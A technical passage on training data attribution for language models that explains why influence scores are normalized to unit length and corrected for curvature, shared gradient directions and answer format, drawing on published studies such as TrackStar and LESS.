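The flattering text, A, now ranks first. Because B's gradient is 5.9 times as long as A's, the limit on the model's change allows 5.9 times as much extra weight for A. Relative influence in effect compares one copy of B, with a predicted effect of 7, to 5.9 copies of A, with a predicted effect of 13. The training set contained one copy of each, so this comparison does not measure what they actually contributed. Whether the discarded gradient length carried information about those contributions depends on what the ranking is for.

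After the control scores were subtracted, making B's gradient ten times as long put B back in first place, but it doesn't change B's cosine.

However, the cosine does not remove the component that B shares with all chat prompts. B still ranks first for the control behavior, with a cosine of 0.37, compared with −0.26 for C and −0.79 for A. Using both corrections, by taking the cosine with the difference between the two average gradients, works better and gives 0.98 for A, 0.29 for C and 0.08 for B.

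The last column uses another limit. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) describes a derivation that fixes how much a training step lowers the loss on the document itself. To lower that loss by a small amount ε, the step must be −εg/‖g‖², so the effect on the behavior is proportional to qᵀg/‖g‖². This overcorrects, because if two documents have gradients in the same direction but one gradient is a tenth as long, the document with the shorter gradient gets ten times the score. As a result, documents that the model already predicts almost perfectly can fill the top of the list. Bacha and George use the cosine in their experiments.

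### Computing the denominator

Computing raw influence requires multiplying each prompt gradient by H⁻¹, or only one averaged gradient for a disposition, while the denominator of relative influence requires this multiplication for every training document. According to *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, the usual iterative method can take several hours for a single vector, which is too slow for tens of thousands of documents. Barshan and colleagues instead approximate H by a matrix made of separate blocks, which is much easier to invert, and compute all the denominators in advance. Since the denominators don't depend on the prompt, the stored values can be reused for every disposition measured on that model.

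The numerator and denominator should use the same approximation of H. Otherwise their ratio is no longer a cosine, and a document whose denominator is too small can return to the top of the ranking. One can check for this by dividing each ℓ-relative score by ‖H^(−1/2)q‖ and looking for values outside −1 to 1.

Some attribution methods don't use H. TracIn, for example, adds up inner products of gradients over checkpoints saved during training. Relative influence, as defined above, applies only to influence functions. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* gives this as one reason for using unit vectors, which work in any of these formulas.

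### Distinct examples and a smaller effect on the model

Barshan and colleagues tested relative influence on small classifiers, not on language models. They trained a logistic regression on MNIST (handwritten digits) and a convolutional network with about 24,000 parameters on CIFAR10 (small photographs in ten classes). For each of 10,000 test images, they found the five training images with the highest positive scores. They pooled these images and counted how many distinct ones the pool contained. They also recorded the probability the model gave to each pooled image's correct label.

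| Score | Distinct images, MNIST | Mean probability, MNIST | Distinct images, CIFAR10 | Mean probability, CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw influence | 4,984 | 0.27 | 4,869 | 0.51 |
| θ-relative | 29,317 | 0.92 | 26,381 | 0.91 |
| ℓ-relative | 30,431 | 0.93 | 26,550 | 0.92 |

Each pool has 50,000 places. On CIFAR10, an image chosen by raw influence filled about ten of them on average, and one chosen by relative influence about two. This repetition is the same symptom as unrelated behaviors sharing a top list, and relative influence greatly reduced it. The probabilities show that raw influence tended to select images the model predicted badly. The images chosen by relative influence may be unusually easy. Their mean probability of 0.92 is probably higher than that of a typical training image, since the CIFAR10 model classified only 73% of test images correctly.

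More distinct examples are not necessarily more influential, so the team also retrained models. For each of 100 random MNIST test images, they found the top training image under each score. They removed that image, retrained the logistic regression with the same random seed, and measured what changed. As a baseline, they removed the training image closest to the test image in its pixels.

| Image removed | Rise in loss on the test image | Distance the parameters moved | Change in the training losses |
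|---|---|---|---|
| Top by raw influence | 0.0106 | 0.039 | 0.879 |
| Top by θ-relative influence | 0.0084 | 0.004 | 0.080 |
| Top by ℓ-relative influence | 0.0086 | 0.004 | 0.068 |
| Nearest neighbor | 0.0048 | 0.003 | 0.044 |

The last column is the square root of the summed squared changes over the training set. Removing raw influence's choice raised the test loss slightly more, but the difference is about as large as the standard errors (0.002 to 0.003), so it had little or no extra effect on the test image. The change to the model was roughly ten times as large.

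Relative influence should maximize the ratio between the effect on the test image and the effect on the model, so the team also computed that ratio for each test image and averaged the results. With the effect on the model measured by parameter distance, the mean ratio was 0.46 for θ-relative influence, 0.48 for ℓ-relative influence and 0.31 for raw influence, with standard errors of about 0.2. Relative influence had the higher mean ratio, as predicted, but its advantage is much smaller than the tenfold difference in parameter movement suggests, and 100 test images are too few to establish it.

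In the one text experiment, Barshan and colleagues trained a small recurrent network to guess a surname's language of origin. For the Russian name "Vasyukov", raw influence returned Russian names that the network had misclassified as Japanese, such as "Tokovoi" and "Bakai", while relative influence returned Russian names ending in "kov". Someone debugging the network might learn more from the misclassified names, and the team suggests that a data scientist with a noisy dataset may want to see both lists.

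### Repairing the scores with a cosine or a distance

Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations*, arrived at the cosine differently. They wanted training examples that a user would accept as an explanation of a prediction, so they set two tests. The first checked whether the top training example had the same class as the model's prediction for the test example. For the second, they randomly merged the original classes into two large ones, trained a model on those, and checked whether the top training example came from the same original class as the test example. They ran the tests on image, text and tabular datasets, with ten repetitions of 500 test examples each.

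Raw influence selected an example of the right class 37% of the time on average, and the plain inner product of gradients did so 70% of the time. Gradient length explains these rates. On CIFAR10, raw influence selected only training examples with extremely long gradients, which were scarce in the data, whatever the class of the test image.

The proposed fix replaces the inner product with a cosine or a distance. Using the cosine in raw influence gives exactly ℓ-relative influence, and it raised the average success rate from 37% to 78%. Using it on plain gradients raised the rate from 70% to 99.6%. On the harder test with merged classes, ℓ-relative influence scored 66% and the cosine of plain gradients scored 75%.

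Despite its average, ℓ-relative influence did little better than guessing on CIFAR10. It found an example of the right class 12% of the time for a convolutional network and 13% for a logistic regression, where guessing would give about 10%. The cosine that used the Fisher matrix instead of H reached 93% and 99% on the same models. For logistic regression the two matrices are equal in theory, so the gap probably comes from how the team estimated or inverted them. A poor estimate of H can therefore hurt a ranking more than normalization helps it, so a ranking by relative influence should be checked against the plain cosine.

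The class test also favors the plain cosine. Hanawa and colleagues show that, for logistic regression, the cosine of two gradients is the cosine of the inputs multiplied by the cosine of the prediction errors. The second cosine can be negative only when the examples have different labels, so much of the success on this test comes from matching the label. The equivalent in a language model would be matching the answer's tokens, which for a disposition may mean matching the stock wording of a refusal rather than the reason for it.

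The distance repair ranks documents by −‖q − g‖², so that a long gradient counts against a document. In the flattery example it puts A first and B last. But unlike the cosine, it depends on the scale of q, which is arbitrary for a disposition, so the cosine is the safer repair. If you sum the gradients of ten prompts instead of averaging them, the prompt gradient becomes (10, 20, 0). The squared distances are then 457 for A, 396 for B and 489 for C, so the outlier, B, ranks first again.

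### What the division cancels

Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, explain why relative influence returns fewer mislabelled examples. In a model with a single output, the gradient of an example's loss is e × φ, where e is the prediction error and φ is the gradient of the output. Only e depends on the label. The numerator of ℓ-relative influence contains e and the denominator contains √(e²), so the size of the error cancels but its sign remains. A mislabelled example with an error of 0.99 therefore no longer has 99 times the weight of a well-predicted one with an error of 0.01. Tailor and colleagues conclude that the score does not depend on the training label, although a label on the other side of the prediction does reverse the score's sign.

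The same thing happens in a language model if the loss covers a single token, because the division cancels the factor (1 − p). This should help with the low-loss penalty, since a one-token refusal that the model has learned almost perfectly no longer scores lower than one it still predicts badly just because its factor is smaller. In a longer document each token has its own factor (1 − p), and dividing by one number for the whole document can't cancel them all.

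Canceling the error makes the ranking worse when the high-loss examples are the ones that taught the model. Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024), in *The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers*, planted labeling rules in a dataset of text messages marked as spam or not spam. One rule made every French message spam. After confirming that the model had learned the rules, they checked what share of the top training examples were messages to which the rule applied, whether or not their labels followed it. The share was between 0.76 and 0.82 for raw influence, depending on the length of the list, and between 0.2 and 0.3 for relative influence. The planted messages had high losses because the labels were ambiguous under the rule, so the normalization pushed them down the list.

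On images of dogs and fish, the same study found relative influence clearly better at returning examples that resembled the test image (an average similarity of 0.68 to 0.76, against 0.50 to 0.52 for raw influence) and that differed from one test image to the next. Both results can be true, because resembling the prompt is different from being responsible for the behavior. The rule experiment is closer to tracing a disposition, because a small set of documents that teaches a model to refuse in one unusual situation resembles a planted rule. If the model still predicts those documents badly, relative influence may rank them too low. However, Nematov and colleagues counted the messages the rule covered and did not retrain without them, so their measure shows which score finds the rule, but not which finds the messages with the largest effect.

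### Large gradients inside a document

Liu and Yang (2024), in *Tracing Privacy Leakage of Language Models to Training Data*, argue that the constraint behind relative influence lacks theoretical support, and that the original evaluation gives no direct evidence that the examples the method finds are the most influential. The second point is fair, but relative influence was never meant to find the examples with the largest total effect. Their more practical objection is that dividing a document's gradient by a single number changes its length but not its direction. If a few tokens with long gradients determine that direction, they still determine it after the division.

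To test this, Liu and Yang invented people with names, birth dates, email addresses, phone numbers and home addresses, and had a language model write their biographies. They fine-tuned other models on the biographies and on questions about the people. When a model answered a held-out question correctly, the score should have ranked that person's biography first. Retraining with one document left out at a time confirmed that the biography was the most influential document for every correct answer they checked.

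| Score | GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | Qwen1.5, 464 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Raw influence with EK-FAC | 9% | 45% |
| θ-relative influence | 22% | 49% |
| Plain gradient cosine | 12% | 3% |
| Each token's gradient scaled to length one, then summed | 94% | 67% |

Relative influence improved on raw influence for both models, but scaling each token's gradient first helped far more, even without a curvature matrix. Each question in this task has a single correct document, which is not true of a disposition, so the size of the gap may not carry over to dispositions.

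Liu and Yang also trained a model on 100 real Chinese texts and used part of each text as its own test item. When the tested part started at the beginning of the text, relative influence, raw influence, the plain cosine and the token-level method found the right text about equally often. When it started 64 tokens later, the accuracy of all but the token-level method fell. The tokens at the beginning of a text had large gradients. In the first setup, these were in both the document gradient and the prompt gradient and helped to match the two. In the second setup, they were only in the document gradient, where they added an unrelated component. Measures of dispositions such as refusal or flattery usually resemble the second setup, because they score a completion that comes after a prompt.

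## Unit-normalized gradients in language models

Computing relative influence requires a multiplication by H⁻¹ for every training document to get its denominator. Language model researchers reduce this computation by first compressing every gradient to a few thousand or tens of thousands of numbers. The curvature matrix of the compressed gradients is small enough to apply to every document, and ℓ-relative influence becomes a cosine between stored vectors.

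### The procedure in order

TrackStar, the method Chang and colleagues built to trace facts to a pretraining corpus, combines all the usual steps. It starts from the gradient of the summed loss, which covers every token of a training document but only the completion of a prompt. Both kinds of gradient then go through the same four steps:

1. Optimizer scaling: divide each component by √v, where v is the average squared gradient of that parameter. Optimizers such as Adam and Adafactor already keep an estimate of v. The division stops parameters with large gradients on every text from dominating the inner product.
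2. Random projection: multiply by a fixed random matrix that turns billions of components into d numbers (65,536 in TrackStar). This roughly preserves inner products and cosines.
3. Curvature correction: multiply by R^(−1/2), where R is the second-moment matrix of the compressed gradients and takes the place of H.
4. Unit normalization: divide the result by its own length.

The score is the inner product of the two final vectors, so it lies between −1 and 1.

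Steps 1 and 3 correct for curvature. Dividing by √v on both sides divides each parameter's contribution to the inner product by v, which amounts to using a diagonal H⁻¹. The matrix R accounts for relations between components, which a diagonal matrix leaves out.

Optimizer scaling has to come before the projection, because each compressed number mixes contributions from many parameters, which can no longer be scaled separately. Bergson's documentation says the scaling must also come before averaging the prompt gradients, because it is non-linear. This holds in *LESS*, where the document's own gradient enters v, the average of squares used to scale it. If v is fixed, as in TrackStar, the scaling is linear, and averaging before or after it gives the same result.

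Projecting the gradients used to be the obstacle because the projection matrix needed too much memory. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn et al., 2024) describes LoGra, a projection that needs far less, and TrackStar uses an equivalent one. For a single token, the gradient of a layer's weights is the product of two vectors, the layer's input and the error signal that comes back from the layers above. LoGra compresses the two vectors separately and multiplies the results. For a model with 8 billion parameters and about 4,000 compressed components, an ordinary projection matrix would take up 128 terabytes, while LoGra's two small matrices take up about one gigabyte.

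Randomly projecting gradients to d numbers adds noise to their inner products. For a query gradient q and an unrelated document gradient g, an ideal random projection gives an error with a standard deviation of ‖q‖‖g‖/√d. A document whose gradient is 60 times as long as usual therefore has 60 times the usual error, and may reach the top of a raw ranking through projection noise alone. After unit normalization, the standard deviation is the same for every document, about 0.004 for d = 65,536. Among hundreds of millions of documents, the largest errors would still reach about six standard deviations, or 0.024, so a very small cosine at the top of a list may be noise.

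The choice of parameters also affects the cosine. TrackStar uses all of them except the token embedding table. *LESSER* (Zhang, Wong and colleagues, 2026) selects training data using only the gradients of the output layer. Across 20 combinations of model and target task, the ranking by output-layer cosine had a median rank correlation of 0.52 with the ranking by full-gradient cosine. Adding half of the model's other layers raised it only to 0.65. Selections from the output layer still trained models about as well, but someone who wants to know which individual documents matter should include most of the network.

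### Why the cosine needs H^(−1/2) on both sides

When the score is an inner product, one can apply the whole curvature correction to the prompt gradient q, because (H⁻¹q)ᵀg and (H^(−1/2)q)ᵀ(H^(−1/2)g) both equal qᵀH⁻¹g.

A cosine also divides by the lengths of the two vectors, which depend on where the correction is applied. If H⁻¹ is applied only to the prompt gradient, the denominator contains ‖g‖, the length of the uncorrected document gradient. For example, a model with two parameters might have H = diag(1, 0.01) and the prompt gradient q = (1, 0.1). One document has the same gradient as the prompt, and another has the gradient (0, 1), which lies entirely along the nearly flat axis.

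| Calculation | Document with the prompt's gradient | Document along the flat axis |
|---|---|---|
| Raw influence, qᵀH⁻¹g | 2 | 10 |
| H⁻¹ on the prompt side, then unit normalization | 0.20 | 0.995 |
| Unit normalization, then H^(−1/2) on both sides | 1.98 | 9.95 |
| H^(−1/2) on both sides, then unit normalization | 1 | 0.71 |

A document with the same gradient as the prompt should be a perfect match, and only the last calculation ranks it first. Correcting only the prompt gradient and normalizing before the curvature correction both divide the raw score by ‖g‖, up to a constant, so they give the same ranking and keep the raw score's full preference for flat directions. The first error can't be detected from the output, because 0.20 and 0.995 are both valid cosines. When a user asks for both curvature correction and unit normalization, Bergson automatically applies H^(−1/2) to the prompt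 and document gradients.

Applying the correction only to the document's gradient gives a valid but different score. The document's vector is then the parameter change that the document causes, and the score is θ-relative influence. *LESS* deliberately takes this approach, using the cosine between the plain prompt gradient and the update that Adam would make on the document.

### Tracing facts with and without unit normalization

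Chang and colleagues tested each step on an 8-billion-parameter model they had trained on C4, a corpus of 365 million web passages. They wrote prompts for 5,415 facts, such as the country where Carleton College is located, and ranked candidate texts by their influence on the correct answer. In one experiment, the candidates were 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, and an average of 2.5 sentences stated each fact. In the other, the candidates were all the C4 passages, and a second language model judged whether a passage stated the fact. People checked 200 of these judgments and found that the second model had wrongly accepted 13% of one half and wrongly rejected 11% of the other.

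Chang and colleagues used two measures. Mean reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the rank of the first text that states the fact, averaged over all facts. A text in fourth place counts 0.25. The tail-patch score is how much the probability of the correct answer rises when the finished model is trained for one more step on a single retrieved text. They averaged the rise over the top ten texts for every fact.

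| Score | Rank measure, sentences | Gain, sentences | Rank measure, C4 | Gain, C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner product | 0.064 | 0.35% | – | – |
| Inner product, optimizer scaling | – | – | 0.003 | 0.04% |
| Cosine | 0.266 | 0.65% | – | – |
| Cosine, optimizer scaling | 0.300 | 0.71% | 0.252 | 1.95% |
| Cosine, curvature matrix | 0.290 | 0.85% | – | – |
| Cosine, optimizer scaling and curvature matrix | 0.295 | 0.87% | – | – |
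| TrackStar (as above, with a mixed curvature matrix) | 0.365 | 0.90% | 0.338 | 2.11% |

Unit normalization made the largest difference of any step. On the sentences, it quadrupled the rank measure, while the choice between optimizer scaling, the curvature matrix and both changed it by only 0.01. On C4, adding unit normalization to optimizer scaling raised the rank measure from 0.003 to 0.252.

The larger effect on C4 probably has to do with text length. Wikipedia sentences are all fairly short, while C4 passages run up to 2,048 tokens, and TrackStar sums the loss over tokens. Without normalization, the top results on C4 were often long, irrelevant passages, as expected from the derivation for summed losses.

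The size of the candidate pool matters too. When Chang and colleagues tested TRAK, an older method, with only 300 wrong candidates per fact, it reached 0.401 on a rank measure, but it scored 0.001 on all 19.6 million sentences. They attribute the drop largely to the output function TRAK differentiates and to its lack of unit normalization. A sample of a few hundred documents may contain none with unusually large gradients, so a score that works on a sample still has to be checked on the full corpus.

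The two measures do not always agree, because the documents that look right to a reader are not always the ones that affect the model most. BM25, a keyword search that does not use the model, scored 0.592 on the rank measure for the sentences, well above TrackStar, but its texts raised the answer's probability by only 0.41%. The sentences known to state the fact raised it by 0.52%, compared with 0.90% for the texts TrackStar chose.

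### Why the gain in probability is surprising

According to the first-order estimate, ηqᵀg, selecting documents by inner product should give the highest tail-patch scores. Relative scores such as the cosine limit the change to the model, but the tail-patch score does not, so Chang and colleagues expected that documents with large effects on everything might still score well on it. Instead, the documents selected from C4 by inner product raised the probability by 0.04%, compared with 1.95% for those selected by cosine.

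Their explanation is that normalization removes noise. A document with an unusually large gradient norm may have a large inner product because of estimation errors, in which case training on it doesn't produce the predicted effect. Liu and Yang's retraining experiments on single tokens support this, since the error in their influence estimates grew with the gradient norm.

The optimizer may be another reason. The formula ηqᵀg describes plain gradient descent, where a gradient ten times as long produces a step ten times as long. Chang and colleagues took their extra step with the settings from pretraining, which used Adafactor, and the standard form of Adafactor caps the size of each update. If the cap took effect, a step on an outlier was no larger than a step on an ordinary document, and the gain depended only on alignment. A comparison of the two scores should therefore use the model's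 original optimizer for the test step.

In this test the cosine predicted total effect better than the raw score did, which weakens the usual argument for the raw score, that it measures total effect while the cosine measures something narrower. But the test covers only a single step at the end of training and prompts about single facts, so it does not show how the model would have turned out without the documents, or whether the same holds for a disposition.

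### Choosing training data by inner product or cosine

*LESS* tests normalization by measuring what a model learns from the selected documents. It scored about 270,000 instruction-tuning examples against a few examples from a target benchmark, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the top 5%, and tested the model on that benchmark. The target benchmarks were MMLU, which has multiple-choice exam questions; TydiQA, which has questions in nine languages with short answers from a passage; and BBH, which has reasoning problems with worked solutions.

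| Benchmark | Random 5% | Top by inner product | Top by cosine | Mean length, inner product | Mean length, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 46.5 | 47.3 | 50.2 | 11 | 15 |
| TydiQA | 52.7 | 52.3 | 56.2 | 20 | 44 |
| BBH | 38.9 | 37.4 | 41.5 | 19 | 101 |

Selection by inner product did no better than random selection on two of the three benchmarks, while selection by cosine beat random selection by 3 to 4 points on all three. Much of the difference comes from the inner product's bias toward short answers, which were selected even for BBH, where the model needs to write out its reasoning. Selection by cosine gave short answers for MMLU, where an answer is a single letter, and answers of about average length for BBH.

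The comparison is flawed because the budget limited the number of examples rather than tokens. The cosine's selection for BBH contains five times as many tokens as the inner product's, and more training text may help by itself. On MMLU, however, the cosine's examples were only a third longer and the gain was still 2.9 points, so extra text is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Giving every document a vector of the same length does not by itself ensure good selections. LESS also tested replacing each component of the gradient with its sign, which makes all the vectors equally long. Selections made this way averaged 47.8 over the three benchmarks, compared with 49.7 for ordinary gradients and 50.5 for Adam updates. Using only the signs distorts the gradient's direction because tiny components get as much weight as large ones.

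Zhang and colleagues tested whether cosine scores are informative below the highest-ranked examples. They sorted a pool of 197,196 instruction examples by LESS score, divided it into ten equal bins, and trained a separate model on the top 500 examples of each bin. The loss on the target examples generally rose from the most similar bin to the least similar, with a mean rank correlation of 0.89 over 20 combinations of model and task. The correlation was 0.06 for a method that compares the model's internal states instead of gradients. The test used the same target examples for scoring and for measuring the loss, so it doesn't show whether the results hold for new examples of the same task.

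In the same study, LESS's gain over random selection depended heavily on the task. It beat random selection on TydiQA for all four models and all three budgets, by 0.8 to 12.7 points. On a code-generation benchmark it scored below random selection in nine of the twelve comparisons, although many of the differences were within the noise. Unit normalization can improve a gradient score on tasks where the score is informative, but it does not make the score informative on every task.

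### How much the ranking changes

Choe and colleagues applied influence functions to three language models and a billion tokens of web text. They found that the plain score often ranked documents with large gradient norms as the most valuable, so they switched to ℓ-relative influence. Llama 3 8B responded to a prompt for a new product with a pitch for a device that controls dreams, and the top document was a science article about inducing lucid dreams. The evidence consists of examples like this, which look sensible, but the paper doesn't compare the two scores side by side. For Pythia, a weaker model, the top documents often had no visible connection to the output. One explanation they offer is that the gradient of an incoherent output contains little meaningful information, which no normalization can fix.

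The paper describes dividing the score by the document's self-influence rather than by its square root. Taken literally, that would overcorrect in the same way as dividing by ‖g‖².

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compares the rankings from different methods but does not test which method is more accurate. The study fine-tuned seven models on each of five datasets. For each combination, it scored a sample of 1,000 documents with raw gradients, unit-length gradients, Adam-scaled gradients and influence functions. The four methods represented documents in similar ways but agreed only moderately on full rankings. Schoenegger and Roth also used one method's scores to predict which of two random documents another method ranked higher. Between gradient methods, the accuracy averaged over models and tasks was above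 0.75.

If raw and unit-length gradients order 0.75 of random document pairs the same way, that is weak evidence that they rank documents similarly. Dividing by a length never changes a score's sign, so both methods agree on any pair with one positive and one negative score. If half of the scores are positive, these make up half of all random pairs. Chance agreement on the other half brings the total to 0.75, even if gradient norms alone decided the order of every pair with matching signs. Random pairs also rarely include the top hundred documents, which are the ones people read.

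Adam scaling and influence functions agreed less on the dataset closest to general chat training, where accuracy fell to 0.56, barely above chance. Two curvature corrections that seem interchangeable in theory can therefore rank the examples in an ordinary instruction-tuning set quite differently.

### Repetitive passages

Some documents unrelated to the prompt still rank high by cosine. Chang and colleagues found that, in a small share of cases, TrackStar returned long or repetitive passages with little connection to the fact, or passages that repeated the answer many times. One prompt asked for the language of "Présent", and the model answered English. The third-ranked passage out of 365 million was a web page that repeated a notice about the languages an entry was available in, with "English" in every copy.

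They suspect that the repeated statements, each slightly relevant, add up to a high score because the gradient covers the whole passage. Dividing by the gradient's length only partly counteracts this. Suppose a document has 20 sentences whose gradients are equally long and point in unrelated directions, and one of them has a cosine of 0.2 with the prompt gradient. The whole gradient is √20 times as long as one sentence's, so the document's cosine is 0.2/√20, or about 0.045. A document that repeats the relevant sentence 20 times keeps the full cosine of 0.2 if all the copies' gradients point in the same direction.

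Normalization can move repetitive text up the list, because well-predicted copies may have short gradients, and normalization stops short gradients from lowering a document's score. Scaling each token's gradient separately, as Liu and Yang did, would go further and restore the full weight of every copy. Checking how well each top document compresses is a simple safeguard, since a file that ordinary compression software shrinks to a tenth of its size is mostly repetition.

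### A direction that most documents share

Cosine scores are also high when both gradients contain a component that nearly all texts share. Zhang and colleagues compared the gradients of random batches of 128 instruction examples and found a median cosine of 0.81 between batches.

The cosine of 0.81 is between batches of 128 documents, and individual documents are much less alike. If each document's gradient is a common part plus an individual part that averages out over a batch, the individual part must have about 30 times the squared length of the common part to produce this figure. Two single documents would then have a cosine of about 0.03.

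But the average prompt gradient for a disposition is also a kind of batch average. If the prompts behaved like these training examples and the disposition added nothing, the averages over two separate sets of 300 prompts would have a cosine of about 0.9. Each document would have a cosine of around 0.18 with the common direction, and a ranking by cosine would mostly order documents by how typical they are. The prompts' shared behavior does add something, but its effect on the ranking is mixed with the effect of this common component.

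Zhang and colleagues' remedy is centering, which subtracts the mean gradient μ of random training data before comparing. For a ranking, the centered score is

cos(q̄ − μ, g − μ)

After centering, batches that LESS had chosen for the same task had a median similarity of 0.53 with each other. Their similarity to batches chosen using output-layer gradients was 0.29, and their similarity to random batches was about zero. Most of these differences did not show up in the raw cosine similarities.

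Subtracting the same estimate of μ from both sides biases every similarity upward, because the estimate's error is multiplied by itself and the product is positive. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by using two estimates from separate random samples.

Centering the prompt gradient removes most of the common direction's effect on document rankings. If q̄ − μ has almost no component along that direction, the matching part of a document's gradient adds almost nothing to the score. In the flattery example, if μ is (1, 0, 0), the component that all chat prompts share, centering the prompt gradient lowers the cosine of the outlier B from 0.52 to 0.08 for flattery and from 0.37 to −0.08 for the control behavior. Centering the document gradients as well can make the ranking worse when their lengths vary a lot, because a gradient much shorter than μ becomes roughly −μ.

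### TrackStar's mixed curvature matrix

Chang and colleagues deal with shared components in a different way. An ordinary curvature matrix had not removed the documents that mimic a prompt template, such as "is located in the following country", so they built the matrix from two sources:

R = λ R_eval + (1 − λ) R_train

R_train comes from the gradients of training documents and R_eval from the gradients of the prompts. Directions that are large in most prompts' gradients, including those from the template, have large entries in R_eval, so multiplying by R^(−1/2) shrinks them. Chang and colleagues chose λ so that about 1,000 of the 65,536 components shrink. This required 0.90 for the Wikipedia sentences and 0.99 for C4, whose longer passages have larger gradients. On the Wikipedia sentences, the mixed matrix raised the rank measure from 0.295 to 0.365. Bergson offers the same mixture and also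 targets 1,000 components by default.

The method suits facts because the prompts share a template and differ in the fact, which is what matters. With a disposition, the behavior of interest is what the prompts share, so the mixed matrix cannot separate it from the template. R_eval is the sum of the prompts' covariance and the matrix q̄q̄ᵀ, which contains everything the prompts have in common. By the Sherman–Morrison formula for the inverse of a matrix plus an outer product, adding q̄q̄ᵀ to a curvature matrix changes every document's cosine with q̄ but never their order, so this term removes neither the template nor the disposition from the ranking.

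When the prompts all cover a single disposition, the mixed matrix can thus shrink differences between them, such as their topics, but it does not change the template's share of the averaged ranking. Computing R_eval from control prompts that have the same template and answer format but do not show the behavior may work better, because the matrix would then shrink the template more than the disposition. The published ablations cover only facts, so this variant would need its own test.

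### Answer format

Some of the similarity between two gradients comes from the format of the answers. When Kim and colleagues rewrote benchmarks in several answer formats, the gradients aligned by type of format rather than by benchmark. They used 64 examples for each of the 35 combinations of benchmark and format, and computed the loss only on the answer.

Their correction for noise compares the cosine between two datasets with the cosines inside each one. With c_A as the average cosine between two examples of dataset A, and ĉ as the average cosine between an example from A and one from B, the corrected value is

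ĉ / √(c_A c_B)

If pairs of examples within each dataset have an average cosine of 0.1 and pairs from different datasets average 0.04, the corrected cosine is 0.4. This estimates the cosine between the two datasets' average directions, which is what matters for a disposition because q̄ is also an average over many prompts.

The 280 pairs that shared neither benchmark nor type of format had a mean of −0.001 and a standard deviation of 0.008, so the value of about 0.4 for a shared type of format is far larger than the variation among unrelated pairs. The pattern held for eight models from four families, and at checkpoints from early pretraining through instruction tuning. The near-zero mean for unrelated pairs suggests that the common direction in Zhang and colleagues' random batches is not universal. That direction may reflect what most answers in that pool have in common, such as being written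 in prose.

Kim and colleagues then examined the examples that LESS had selected by cosine. The target's answer format was more common in each selection than in the whole pool. Letter answers were 3.7 times as common in the MMLU selection, worked reasoning was 2.4 times as common in the BBH selection, and short answers were 1.9 times as common in the TydiQA selection. Letter answers were still only about 3% of the MMLU selection, because they made up just 0.9% of the pool. Short answers made up a quarter of the pool and almost half of the TydiQA selection.

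The experiment may overstate how strong the effect is for longer answers. An answer such as "B" or "True" contains little besides its format, whereas a paragraph of flattery can contain much more content. Kim and colleagues also point out that training on data in the matching format often improves benchmark scores. They object to inferring that a document with a high cosine teaches the skill the prompt requires, but they do not dispute that such data influence the model.

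In refusals, form and behavior are hard to tell apart. Schoenegger and Roth read the nearest neighbors of individual training examples using raw gradients, mean-subtracted gradients, and two methods that use no gradients. Safety refusals and statements about the model's knowledge cutoff date sometimes appeared in the same neighborhood, although their topics are unrelated. Both are short, stock replies about what the assistant cannot do. A high cosine similarity between them may reflect shared wording or a shared tendency to decline, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

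Varying the format of the target answers reduces the format's effect on the inner product. If all the prompts for a disposition have the same format, the format stays in q̄ at full strength. If the prompts are spread evenly over three formats with unrelated gradient directions, a document that matches one of them gets only a third of the format's contribution, while the behavior shared by all three keeps its full weight.

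## Normalizing each prompt before averaging

Scaling document gradients to length one stops a document from ranking high because of its length alone. But prompt gradients also differ in length, and a plain average weights each prompt by the length of its gradient:

(1/M) Σⱼ qⱼᵀg = (‖g‖/M) Σⱼ ‖qⱼ‖ cos(qⱼ, g)

A prompt whose gradient is ten times as long as the others' counts as much as ten of them.

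### Why one prompt can determine the ranking

Prompt gradients vary in length mostly because the model gives some target answers a lower probability than others. If a model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.99 on most harmful prompts and 0.5 on one, the factor (1 − p) makes the gradient for that one prompt about 50 times as long, so the ranking mostly reflects the prompt on which the model is least likely to refuse. Luo and colleagues had another model write their 300 target answers in randomly chosen styles, which probably made some answers much less probable than others.

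Answer length matters too. Bergson sums the loss over tokens by default, so long target answers usually have longer gradients and therefore more weight.

A formula from survey statistics gives the effective number of prompts in a weighted average:

(Σⱼ ‖qⱼ‖)² / Σⱼ ‖qⱼ‖²

If all 300 gradients have length 1, the result is 300. If one of them has length 50 instead, the result is 44.

This weighting is correct if the measured behavior is the average log-probability of the target answers. The plain average is then the exact gradient of that measure, and the least likely answers have the most room to improve. But researchers usually report a disposition as a rate, such as the share of harmful requests that the model refuses. Raising the probability of one refusal from one in a million to one in a thousand adds 6.9 to the summed log-probability, though the model still almost never gives that refusal.

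### Averaging first or normalizing first

A user who asks for cosine scores can get either of two rankings. One method averages the prompt gradients and scales the result to length one:

cos(q̄, g) = q̄ᵀg / (‖q̄‖ ‖g‖)

Dividing by the length ‖q̄‖ rescales every document's score by the same factor, so it doesn't change the documents' order or reduce the weight of the prompt with the long gradient.

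The other method scales each prompt gradient to length one and then averages:

(1/M) Σⱼ cos(qⱼ, g) = ūᵀg / ‖g‖,  with ū = (1/M) Σⱼ qⱼ/‖qⱼ‖

The vector ū generally points in a different direction from q̄, so the documents' ranking can change. Normalizing adds little computation, because the program can scale each prompt gradient as it computes it, add it to a running sum, and still take only one inner product per document. If the score includes a curvature correction, normalization should use the lengths after the correction.

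Bergson has one option that normalizes the individual gradients and another that normalizes the aggregated gradient, which its documentation says has no effect on relative rankings. One recipe for cosine similarity in the documentation averages the prompt gradients without normalizing them and applies unit normalization only at the scoring step, which leaves the prompts with unequal weights. A command in Bergson's *Gradient Collection* turns on both unit normalization and averaging, as does the sample configuration that Quirke and colleagues print for TrackStar.

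You can test any software by multiplying one prompt's gradient by ten before the averaging step and ranking the documents again. If the order changes, the prompts' weights depend on the lengths of their gradients.

### Normalizing documents, prompts or both

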